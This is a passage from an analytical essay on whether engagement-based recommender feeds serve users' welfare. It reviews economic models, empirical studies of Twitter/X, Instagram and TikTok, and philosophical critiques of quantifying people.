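Ruth views ten items in each of the last three feeds. A company that measured only the length of her sessions couldn't tell the feeds apart, although one is worth 10 to her, another 2 and another nothing. If the company raised *p* slightly above 5/6, she would stop visiting, and its engagement figures would have risen steadily until then. This is how the model explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

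Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for users than the best feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The padded feed is an example of the second case, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have done. This case doesn't involve impulsiveness, so a company that maximises engagement could choose a worse feed even for users with perfect self-control.

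They also prove that in the salad case, where nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. If *p* never exceeds *α* and *v̄* always stays within *β* of some value *v₀*, the user loses at most 2*β*E[T] + *α*(*v₀* + *β*)/(1−*α*), where E[T] is the time spent on the best available feed. With *α* and *β* at 0.05, *v₀* at 2 and a best feed that lasts five items, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a utility of roughly 5.

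Some moreishness can be good for users, because gripping videos are often better. If each item's value rises with *p*, say *v̄* = 2 + 0.8*p*, then Ruth's utility rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it sees T and not S. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from the same data would fail for the same reason, so better motives alone wouldn't solve the problem.

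This result depends heavily, however, on counting only what system 2 gets from the feed. In the third feed, Ruth's last five items give system 2 nothing. If she got a modest pleasure from each, worth 1, and that pleasure counted, it would offset the time they took and her utility would still be 5. The model stipulates that it doesn't count. Many people will agree about the last handful of chips, but someone who thinks idle pleasure is part of a good evening needn't agree. But the model also favours platforms in one respect, because it assumes that system 2 knows in advance how sessions tend to go. A real user who expects sessions to go better than they do could keep coming back to a feed that leaves her worse off.

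### From choice to preference, and from preference to welfare

Most recommender research, unlike this model, does not specify whose preferences count, according to the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) in *Like It or Not*. Researchers in the field usually describe recommenders as estimating what users prefer and so recommending items that are good for them. This description contains a moral justification for recommenders, which is that they make people better off by giving them what they prefer. To support it, researchers would have to explain which preferences are relevant to welfare and how choices provide information about them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it refers vaguely to economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. They therefore question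 whether recommenders have any real information about the preferences that matter.

A team that judges its feed by engagement checks one set of behaviour against another, and has no separate sign that anyone is better off. An engineer might reply that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but those doctors could ask patients whether their headaches had gone.

Kreitner, writing about law and economics, calls this kind of reasoning a "double proxy" because it uses choices as a proxy for preferences and preferences as a proxy for welfare. The two substitutions fail for different reasons.

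Choices don't show preferences when people are mistaken about what they are choosing. Someone who steps into the road believing it is clear has no preference for being run over, and someone who opens a video titled "You won't believe what she said to the umpire" may have no interest in what she said. Choices also depend on constraints. Kreitner's main example is money, since a rich family may pay more for a medicine than a poor family that needs it more. On a free feed, the shortlist is the tighter constraint, because Ruth can't click on a post that the candidate search missed. A user might also want thoughtful, long history videos without having engaged with many, as *CTRL-Rec* (2025) points out, and a log of their past clicks would contain little evidence of that wish.

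Even if the software overcame these problems and identified exactly what Ruth preferred, it might not identify what was good for her. She might want a diet video because she believes something false about diets. She might be miserable watching hours of war reporting but continue because she feels she owes it to the people in it, which is close to what Sen called commitment. It would be strange to call her misery a benefit, but also strange to hide the reporting to improve her mood.

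Whether satisfying a preference is itself a benefit depends on the theory of welfare. Kreitner gives the example of a diner who orders chicken, but the waiter brings steak by mistake, and it is the best meal the diner has had in years. The mistake helped the diner if welfare is pleasure, but did harm if welfare is strictly getting what one prefers. A recommender that pleases people with something they didn't ask for does what the waiter did. A company that praises its software both for knowing what people want and for showing them things they'd never have asked for is therefore appealing to both theories.

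The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) argues more modestly that preferences are evidence of welfare when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit, and Kreitner adopts this view. When those conditions don't hold, researchers can try to work out what Ruth would prefer if she knew the facts and thought clearly. But the more they correct her preferences, the more they replace what she wants with what they think she should want.

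One response is to recommend less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which concerns suggested destinations and routes, proposes that when a recommendation may well leave someone worse off, the system should either recommend nothing or offer something safer. That seems sensible when the suggestion is a long drive to a restaurant, but it is harder to apply to an endless feed, where recommending nothing would mean stopping the feed.

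### Would asking people do any better?

Defenders of behavioural signals often reply that asking people what they want is worse, because people misreport it, sometimes on purpose. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2022) notes that people may misrepresent their views to get more favourable recommendations. This is a real problem when an answer directly changes what the person sees. It is much less of one when a company surveys a sample of users to choose between two versions of a feed, because no single answer will make much difference to the person who gives it. People can also game clicks, for example by not opening a video that interests them because they don't want to be recommended more like it.

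Honest answers have faults as well. Sgarro and Ramachandran observe that an agreeable person, or one who has got used to a bad situation, may report the same satisfaction as someone much better served. Apps also ask for feedback so often that people answer without much thought, and a four-star rating can be as reflexive as a click.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that surveys also yield orders of magnitude less data than logs, so a company can't rank every video for every person by asking. They would instead use the answers to check what engagement indicates about satisfaction. If changes to the feed that lengthen sessions also tend to lower reported satisfaction, the company should rely less on session length. It can also compare sessions of different lengths, and a few thousand answers could be enough to show whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. In their model,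 satisfaction eventually rises with session length when *q* is greater than *p* and eventually falls when *p* is greater than *q*.

A simpler question is how long people meant to stay. If Ruth wanted five items and consumed eight, then in the model the other three are due to moreishness, so *p*/(1−*p*) = 3 and *p* = 3/4. Eliminating that overrun would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has no overrun.

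A small survey sample is easier to correct than an unrepresentative one. People who answer a pop-up may be more patient than those who dismiss it, and a pop-up inside an app can't reach anyone who has deleted the app. In the model, those are the people for whom using the feed became worse than not using it. A company would have to contact them some other way, and few former users want to fill in a survey.

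Behaviour often does track liking, and this is the strongest reply to the argument. Nearly everyone would rather have Netflix's suggestions than titles drawn at random. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views may simply be the best. But a recommender could do better than a random draw and still suggest plenty of things that people regret watching.

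Behaviour can also reveal more than Brown allows if a company changes the setting and observes the effect. If a feed suggests a break, users who are still interested will carry on, while those who were only being pulled along may well leave, so a large number of departures suggests that the content was moreish. Similarly, if autoplay, which starts the next video unprompted, raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both tests record only behaviour, yet they help to separate cases that looked identical. The inference relies on an assumption from outside the log, namely that breaks bring system 2 back and autoplay keeps it away.

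### Where the inference holds

Kreitner thinks the double proxy works well for ordinary shopping, where people compare familiar goods, know roughly what they are getting and buy for themselves. Some online content meets similar conditions. When Ruth searches for how to regrout a shower, picks one of several clearly titled videos and watches to the end, we can reasonably infer that she wanted it and that it helped. We can't infer that she will still be interested in grouting after that evening.

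A click is weakest as evidence of a preference when it comes to clickbait, gossip that plays automatically and taunts that Ruth can't resist answering. People choose these quickly, if at all, and often know little beforehand about what they'll get. The chips at the party also did well, so the companies that run feeds have most reason to doubt that clicks show a preference when such items do unusually well.

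A click can be stronger or weaker evidence of a preference depending on how many options the screen shows. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to let the user pick from several previews, any of which may appeal to system 1. If each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three previews and 88 percent with twenty. Ruth's click on a page full of thumbnails may therefore be less deliberate than her click on a short list, even though the page gives her more to choose from.

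Opening the app is better evidence of a preference than staying on it, because in the model system 2 decides whether to open it. If sessions get longer while fewer people turn up each day, the company has probably made its feed more moreish and less valuable. This inference holds only when people decide for themselves to visit. If a friend sends Ruth a link and she is still watching forty minutes later, her visit is weak evidence of a preference.

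## Whether users endorse what engagement ranking shows them

Brown's argument depends on whether people would disown much of what engagement ranking shows them. Testing this requires recording what a feed shows people and then asking those same people what they think of it. Researchers have asked about single posts, values, hours of use and whole platforms, with mixed results.

### Ranked or chronological

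The most direct test used Twitter feeds from February 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds, covering the screen so that they didn't see the tweets before the survey. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. They shuffled the two sets together and asked participants about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

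People preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread). In a random pair with one tweet from each feed, the ranked tweet would be rated higher about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse by 0.18 standard deviations, so the ranked tweet would be rated higher about 45 times in 100. These conversions are rough because they assume bell-shaped ratings, while participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent.

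The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Readers reported that the ranked feed made them feel more of all four emotions the survey measured: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds bring users back.

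Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Time spent and stated preference therefore both favour the ranked feed for tweets in general, though the stated preference is very slight, but they seem to differ for political tweets. This supports a narrower claim than Brown's, that engagement ranking picked political tweets people wanted less than those in the chronological feed, and presumably did slightly better than chronological order on the rest.

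The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the other side were removed, and hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side were removed. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ruth might similarly be glad to lose the taunts about her favourite player and keep the ones about his rival. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for people to approve of.

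The audit has other weaknesses. It covers one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. A chronological feed is also an imperfect record of what people deliberately chose, because they follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

The head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, made the opposite case in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law about turning ranking off. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reported his claims that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent and satisfaction drops sharply. Mosseri said this happens because such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". Constantin answers that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, which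 is plausible. But she describes Mosseri as arguing only that people engage less, which leaves out the satisfaction scores. Those scores matter more here, because if people try a chronological feed and report that they like it less, a critic can't dismiss the result as a misreading of clicks.

Company figures could be the best evidence, because Instagram can randomly assign millions of people to either feed, follow them for months and survey them. To weigh Mosseri's figures, though, an outsider would need to know whether people had chosen the chronological feed or Instagram had assigned it, how long they had used it, and what the survey questions were. "As much as 50 percent" is also a maximum, so the average fall could be much smaller. Mosseri was speaking against a proposal that would affect his company, so he had a reason to choose the most striking numbers.

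The wording of a satisfaction survey could greatly affect its results. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But the recommendations based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off and more satisfied with how they had spent their time, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that asks "Did you enjoy this?" could therefore get the opposite result from one that asks "Was this worth your time?", even though both could honestly report the answers as satisfaction.

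Polls tend to contradict Mosseri. In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. The heaviest social media users, however, preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 percent to 38 percent.

A poll can reach people who have given up on an app. But it records what people think they would prefer, and someone who has never spent a week with a chronological feed may not realise how many posts from brands it would show. The heaviest users' answers are hard to interpret because people who like ranked feeds may use them more, or long use may get people accustomed to them. A single poll can't separate these explanations.

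Another difference is that YouGov counts each person once, while a company's engagement total counts each hour. If one person spends four hours a day on an app and three others spend twenty minutes each, the first accounts for 80 percent of the time. A change that pleased the three and annoyed the one could win a vote and still sharply reduce total engagement. Mosseri's claim, at least about engagement, and the poll result could therefore both be correct.

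An experiment would give better evidence than either if it assigned people to each feed for several months, then asked whether they had enjoyed it and whether it was worth their time. Milli and colleagues come closest, but they asked about individual tweets, and a good feed may be more than a collection of tweets that people rate highly one by one.

### Posts that fit people's values

The study that prompted Bier's admission about ragebait was less direct, because it asked people about their values instead of about posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported the importance they placed on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected their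 For You feeds and posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed.

For each participant this gives two orderings of the 19 values, one by how much the person cares about them and one by how much the feed promotes them. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.302 between people's values and the posts of accounts they followed, and −0.150 between their values and what the feed promoted. People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X's selection from those accounts slightly favoured the values they cared about less. It promoted posts expressing security, tradition and conformity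 to rules, and held back posts expressing care, dependability and concern for nature.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) goes further, opening with the claim that X's algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". But the promotion figures seem to come from one regression over all the participants' posts, so they describe a general tendency in the feed. If X promoted tradition to everybody and most people cared more about kindness, the average correlation would be negative even if X had learned nothing about any individual user.

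To look for learning, Epstein and colleagues compared people's values with the posts they had reacted to over the next 24 hours.

| Rank correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

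Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well, but replies don't. Replies were only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, so the table doesn't support the summary by Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers suggest, more cautiously, that because X's 2023 weights strongly favoured replies, a small number of quarrels could have had a large effect on what the feed learned to show.

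That would fit the ranking formula well, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 961 labelled acts from 149 people, about 65 (6.8 percent) were replies, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that he couldn't say why the mismatch was worse for Democrats. Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike, or X may have more right-wing posts to argue with. In a replication, the correlation for Democrats was again clearly negative, at −0.199, while for Republicans it was slightly positive, at 0.037.

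Participants didn't seem to notice the mismatch. When they said which values they thought the feed promoted, their answers correlated positively with their own values, at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats. Either people are poor judges of their feeds, in which case a satisfaction survey would miss the problem too, or the study measured something that doesn't bother them much. Someone can care deeply about kindness without wanting to read posts about it, or enjoy a post about Wimbledon's all-white dress code while being indifferent to tradition. This is the study's main weakness as evidence about endorsement. The Twitter audit found smaller effects, but they are easier to interpret because people judged the actual tweets. The study's data also predate X's new ranking system and its changes to the weight on replies.

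Feeds can be ranked by users' values instead of by engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people re-rank their feeds by values they picked. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

### Young adults building a feed

Another way to find out what people endorse is to have them build a feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) did this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to whatever caught their attention. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts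 from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but they didn't react to posts from reliable sources any more often.

Kim and colleagues' study can't show how common the gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one. Only four people were excluded for that reason and 34 remained, which suggests the gap is common, but the test for it was lenient. People counted as having a gap if they gave low-quality news one coin or less and then reacted to posts in that category. If the limit applied to each kind of post separately, an even split would have given each kind 1.25 coins, so someone who gave one coin was hardly rejecting it.

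In interviews, the 20 participants then arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were, by 0.67 standard deviations. The participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking.

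That last result looks more hopeful than the Twitter audit, in which ranking by people's own ratings removed much of the content from the other political side. The task probably explains the difference. Participants described the values that a good feed should have, then chose for somebody else from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced politically. Choosing for an invented person was meant to stop them from flattering themselves, but it also meant that they showed what they think people should see. Ruth might recommend balanced news to a stranger without wanting it herself. The engagement ranking was also a weak comparison, because it put the most popular posts first for everyone, whereas a real feed would have adapted to the reader.

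### Limits on time

People can like every video they see and still wish they had watched fewer. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this in *Digital Addiction* with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Everyone installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits, which took effect the next day and which most of them couldn't immediately override. Although nobody was paid to set a limit, 78 percent of this group set limits tight enough to cut them off and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

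This is unusually good evidence of a second-order desire, because people acted on it and gave up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to the limits. The limit Ruth set the day before shows that she had wanted to stop after forty minutes, which could not be learned from a log showing only that she had watched for an hour.

The researchers also paid a separately randomised group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day lower in the second three-week period after the payments ended, which suggests that the earlier use was partly habit. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured, the 48-minute estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions, including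 how quickly habits fade.

People without limits underestimated their future phone use by only about 4 percent, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users roughly foresee their sessions. Many were still unhappy with how long they spent on their phones.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) revisited the experiment and put the share who set limits at 89 percent. The lower figure probably counts only those who kept using them. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent had said at the start that they didn't want to change how long they used their phones. The limits made people less likely to report using their phones mindlessly or longer than intended, but had no clear effect on happiness. In a later experiment, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram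 for five more weeks improved by only about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index of well-being.

The high uptake is partly due to the surveys, which guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. The experiment also can't separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else on a phone, which is a bigger problem for judging endorsement. Web browsers don't rank posts, and messages from friends can keep someone up as late as recommended videos can. People may also limit their use of an app without disapproving of what is on it, just as someone may limit their drinking and still like wine. The experiment took place before short videos had spread across the major platforms, so the figures for today's feeds may be quite different.

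People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them than without them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. Such valuations usually come from asking people how much money they would need to give up the platform while everyone else stays on it.

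### Wishing a platform away

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) questioned that method in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out the deal. The price depended heavily on who else was leaving.

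| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, when the other participants at the same university are also taking payment to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at once, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are averages. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave, including themselves.

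The usual measure of a platform's value to a user is *S* − *N*, where *S* is what the user gains from the platform compared with a world without it, and *N* is what someone gains, on the same comparison, from being off the platform while others are on it. For TikTok, *S* is −$24 and *S* − *N* is $55, so *N* is −$79. Being left out makes the average student $79 worse off, and using TikTok reduces that loss to $24. It therefore makes sense for each student to stay, even though most would prefer that nobody had to. The most common reason people gave for still using the platforms was fear of missing out.

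This weakens one of the defenders' better arguments, that people who keep coming back to a service must value it. In a collective trap, someone can choose to open an app every morning, without any lapse of self-control, and still be worse off because the app exists.

When the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps, the value stayed large and positive even when everyone was to lose them, so the students weren't merely expressing a dislike of technology. Selection is a more serious worry, because people who are willing to leave a platform may like it less than others do. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

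The result is also about platforms rather than ranking. If everyone on campus used a chronological Instagram, a student who left it would still miss out on what the others were talking about. Ranking may worsen the trap by making the app harder to stop using, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Later work suggests that people who leave a platform they feel trapped on may move straight to another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, surveyed 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, just before a US ban on the app was due to take effect. Users valued Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat more if everyone was going to lose TikTok than if they alone had to give it up. More than 800 students at the University of Chicago also agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes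 on other social apps, compared with between 0.9 and 4.1 in earlier studies of people leaving alone. There was no control group, so some of the increase may have had other causes. Still, a student who would pay to be rid of TikTok may mainly want to be where everyone else is, even if that is another ranked feed.

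## Philosophical objections to turning people into numbers

Even researchers who took people's considered judgements seriously turned those judgements into numbers. Kim and colleagues had participants divide ten coins among posts, and Bursztyn and colleagues put a price on a month without TikTok. Philosophers, historians and sociologists questioned this practice long before platforms ranked feeds, and much of the criticism of recommenders draws on their arguments.

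### Why institutions trust numbers

The historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that institutions often turn to numbers because other people don't trust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. For years the Corps could justify its projects loosely, because the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts. A 1936 law then required it to show that the benefits of each flood-control project exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, attacked its figures in hearings. A rival agency counted benefits differently, and the two reached contradictory results about a dam on the Kings River in California, which they fought over for more than a decade. To avoid more disputes like this, the government moved towards uniform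 methods, and the agencies lost much of their freedom to use their own judgement.

According to the argument, an institution that must justify itself to people who distrust it needs a method that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Close knowledge of a particular place or person can't provide this, because the answer depends on who has the knowledge. So the institution will tend to replace this knowledge with numbers, even when the numbers are less informative.

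In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) repeats an example of Porter's that shows what a standard measure can leave out. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres, but ten of them might keep one family comfortably and leave another hungry.

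This suggests why engagement might appeal to a company even if it were a poor guide to what people want. Two teams that disagree about which version of a feed is better for people like Ruth can still agree on how many minutes she watched. The comparison with the Corps is limited, however, because the Corps's opponents could examine its figures. Porter and Florin discuss in *The Greatest Number* how private companies now rely on clicks, purchases and time spent, where governments relied on planned counts such as censuses. Outsiders can rarely check those companies' records. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore loses the detailed knowledge without offering the public accountability that made the loss worthwhile. X has partly addressed this problem by publishing its weights.

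Porter doesn't think that quantification is "evil or false", and he offers its defenders one of their best replies. He told Florin that rigid rules enforce "a kind of equality". Welfare officials who rely on their own sense of need may favour people close to them, which especially harms anyone they see as different. Quantification can also expose a bias that nobody intended. Milli and colleagues could show that Twitter's feed favoured hostile political tweets because they had measured hostility numerically. If an editor had chosen the tweets by hand, the same bias could have gone unnoticed for years.

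### Different things on one scale

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word commensuration for comparing different things by a common metric. X's ranking formula does this with replies, copied links and seconds of viewing. To put things that differ in kind on one scale, somebody has to choose an exchange rate. If the things themselves don't determine the rate, the resulting order partly reflects that person's choice, even though it looks like a measurement. (Some philosophers go further and hold that certain values can't share a scale at all, but this argument doesn't need that claim.)

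Espeland later studied the US News law school rankings with another sociologist, Michael Sauder. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), she points out that US News applied one formula to schools with different missions, including schools that aimed to train lawyers for public service. The deans could say a lot about what made their schools special, and they were frustrated that outsiders looked at a single number. They couldn't ignore it, because applicants used it. Sauder said that if he were a dean, he would try to teach people that moving one place means nothing, while moving ten may mean something. A feed has to act on even small differences, because it must put one post first even if the next post's score is only 0.001 lower.

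In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) return to a complaint about star ratings that Xavier Amatriain made in a 2011 blog post. Ratings are ordinal, which means they give only an order. Five stars is better than four and four is better than three, but the two steps need not be the same size. Researchers treat the steps as equal when they average ratings or calculate the root mean square error used in the Netflix contest.

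Suppose people rate films from one to five stars, meaning "hated it", "disliked it", "it was all right", "liked it" and "loved it". These ratings are usually numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. But if the step from liking a film to loving it is much bigger than the other steps, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 describe the same answers at least as well.

| Film | Stars given | Average with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
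|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5, 2, 2 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Comedy | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The comedy ranks higher with the first set of labels and the documentary ranks higher with the second, although nobody has changed their mind about either film. The labels also affect prediction errors. If a model predicts "liked it" for someone who loved the film, its squared error is 1 with the usual labels and 9 with the others. Changing the labels could therefore, in principle, change the winner of a contest judged by squared error.

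Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of labels. If each film's ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, and one film's rating is at least as high as the other's in every position, its average will be at least as high under any labels that keep the order. A film rated 3, 4 and 5 therefore has a higher average than the comedy with either set of labels. The labels matter most when a few people love one film and everyone finds the other all right, which is a common choice for a recommender. Using the middle rating would avoid the problem, since it depends only on the order, and the comedy would win by 3 to 2. But the middle rating doesn't reflect that one person loved the documentary.

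Said and colleagues acknowledge that the field has mostly moved from predicting ratings to producing ranked lists, but they argue that its underlying assumptions have changed little. Behavioural signals such as viewing time don't remove the difficulty. A viewer's sixtieth second on a video may not express as much interest as the first, but a formula that gives each second the same weight assumes that it does. An engineer could reasonably reply that the formula only has to produce a good order, which it can do even if the assumption is false. But the engineer then needs some evidence that the order is good, and the precision of the scores doesn't provide it.

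### The person behind the data

In 1990 the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze wrote that individuals were becoming "dividuals". "Individual" literally means someone who can't be divided, but Deleuze thought that computerised institutions divided people into pieces of data and dealt with the pieces. He borrowed an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who had imagined a city where each resident's electronic card opened the barriers, but might not open them on a particular day or between certain hours, regardless of what the resident wanted or said.

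Deleuze's short essay doesn't set out its argument in steps, but one can reconstruct it. An institution of this kind acts only on the data it consults, and the data never describe the whole person, so it never deals with the whole person. This seems right about X, which knows Ruth through her likes, replies and follows, but it doesn't yet show that X does anything wrong. A dentist deals only with Ruth's teeth, and she has no complaint as long as the dentist listens when she says that a different tooth hurts.

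The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, partly in work with Thomas Berns, gives a reason for thinking that the missing part matters. She calls her subject algorithmic governmentality, meaning government by means of data and prediction. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A law, an order or a reason addresses people as subjects, who can understand it and decide whether to go along with it.
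2. Algorithmic government finds correlations in data and uses them to change people's surroundings, which makes some actions more likely.
3. It can therefore influence what people do without giving them anything to accept, refuse or dispute.

If YouTube sent Ruth a message telling her to watch more tennis, she could ask why, but when it simply shows her another match on her phone at 11 p.m., it hasn't made a statement she can question.

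Greene, in *Towards a Normative Evaluation of Personalization*, makes a similar point by comparing a blink with a wink. A log of eyelid movements would record them as the same event, although a blink is a reflex and a wink is a message. Greene claims that many of the "preferences" that recommenders predict are unreflective, like blinks, but doesn't estimate how many. Rouvroy's argument is most convincing for those preferences, but it is too strong as a description of all recommendations. People can still reflect, even if a recommender doesn't need them to. Ruth can read the title of the next match and decide to go to bed. Most of the people to whom Allcott and colleagues offered time limits set some, so they had evidently thought about how their phones affected them.

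In 2011 the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold described companies that inferred the gender of web users from the sites they visited. These companies labelled a user "male" for browsing like people already labelled male, and the label could change when the browsing did. He worries that such categories affect what people see, while the people in them usually can't find out what the categories are or object to them, and so lose some of their say over who others take them to be. Greene similarly asks whether a person would choose to belong to the "community" of users most like them. Ruth, for example, may not want to be grouped with everyone who has ever argued about a line call.

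Machine-made categories can also improve on the ones people already use. An editor with firm ideas about what women of Ruth's age enjoy might never offer her a video about grouting, but a feed based on what she watches would.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, argued in 2019 that privacy should protect what is "incomputable" about a self. Computers can model the same person in several ways, with different results, and she thinks no single model can be the final one. People form their identities partly in response to how others treat them and what others expect, so there is no finished self for a model to copy. If a company settles on one model of a user and arranges her surroundings to suit it, she may grow to resemble it. Hildebrandt would not ban machine learning, but she wants the people it affects to be able to contest how it represents them and to propose alternatives.

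Defenders often reply that every description simplifies. Ruth's friends have an incomplete picture of her, and so does Ruth. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to simplification itself, as Deleuze's readers sometimes do when they use the word "dividual". It doesn't answer Hildebrandt, whose argument is about who gets to correct an incomplete description. A friend who thinks Ruth loves jazz will stop buying her jazz records once she says otherwise.

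Greene thinks European data protection law points towards a remedy, because it gives people rights to see, change and delete their data. Greene would also ask people whether a company's representation of them fits their own sense of who they are. People can check and correct some representations more easily than others. Ruth could look through her viewing history and delete the videos about grouting she watched one evening, but if a company showed her the 256 numbers that represented her in its model, she would not know which to correct.

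Another reply is that human editors and entertainment producers also worked with crude pictures of their audiences. The sociologist Herbert Gans, who observed American television and magazine newsrooms in the 1960s and 1970s, found that journalists knew little about their actual audience and paid little attention to its feedback. Porter recounts how the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who took a job in radio research after emigrating to America, recoiled when asked to "measure culture". Yet Adorno conceded that counting suited the study of mass entertainment, because its producers already planned it almost statistically.

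Recommenders weren't the first to reduce audiences to numbers, and the age of wise editors that some critics compare them with hardly existed. But the reduction is harder for people to notice with recommenders. Everyone who bought a newspaper saw the same front page, so readers could see what its editor thought of them and complain together. A recommender gives each user a separate feed, and users can't easily tell whether a neighbour's looks any different.

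### Value capture

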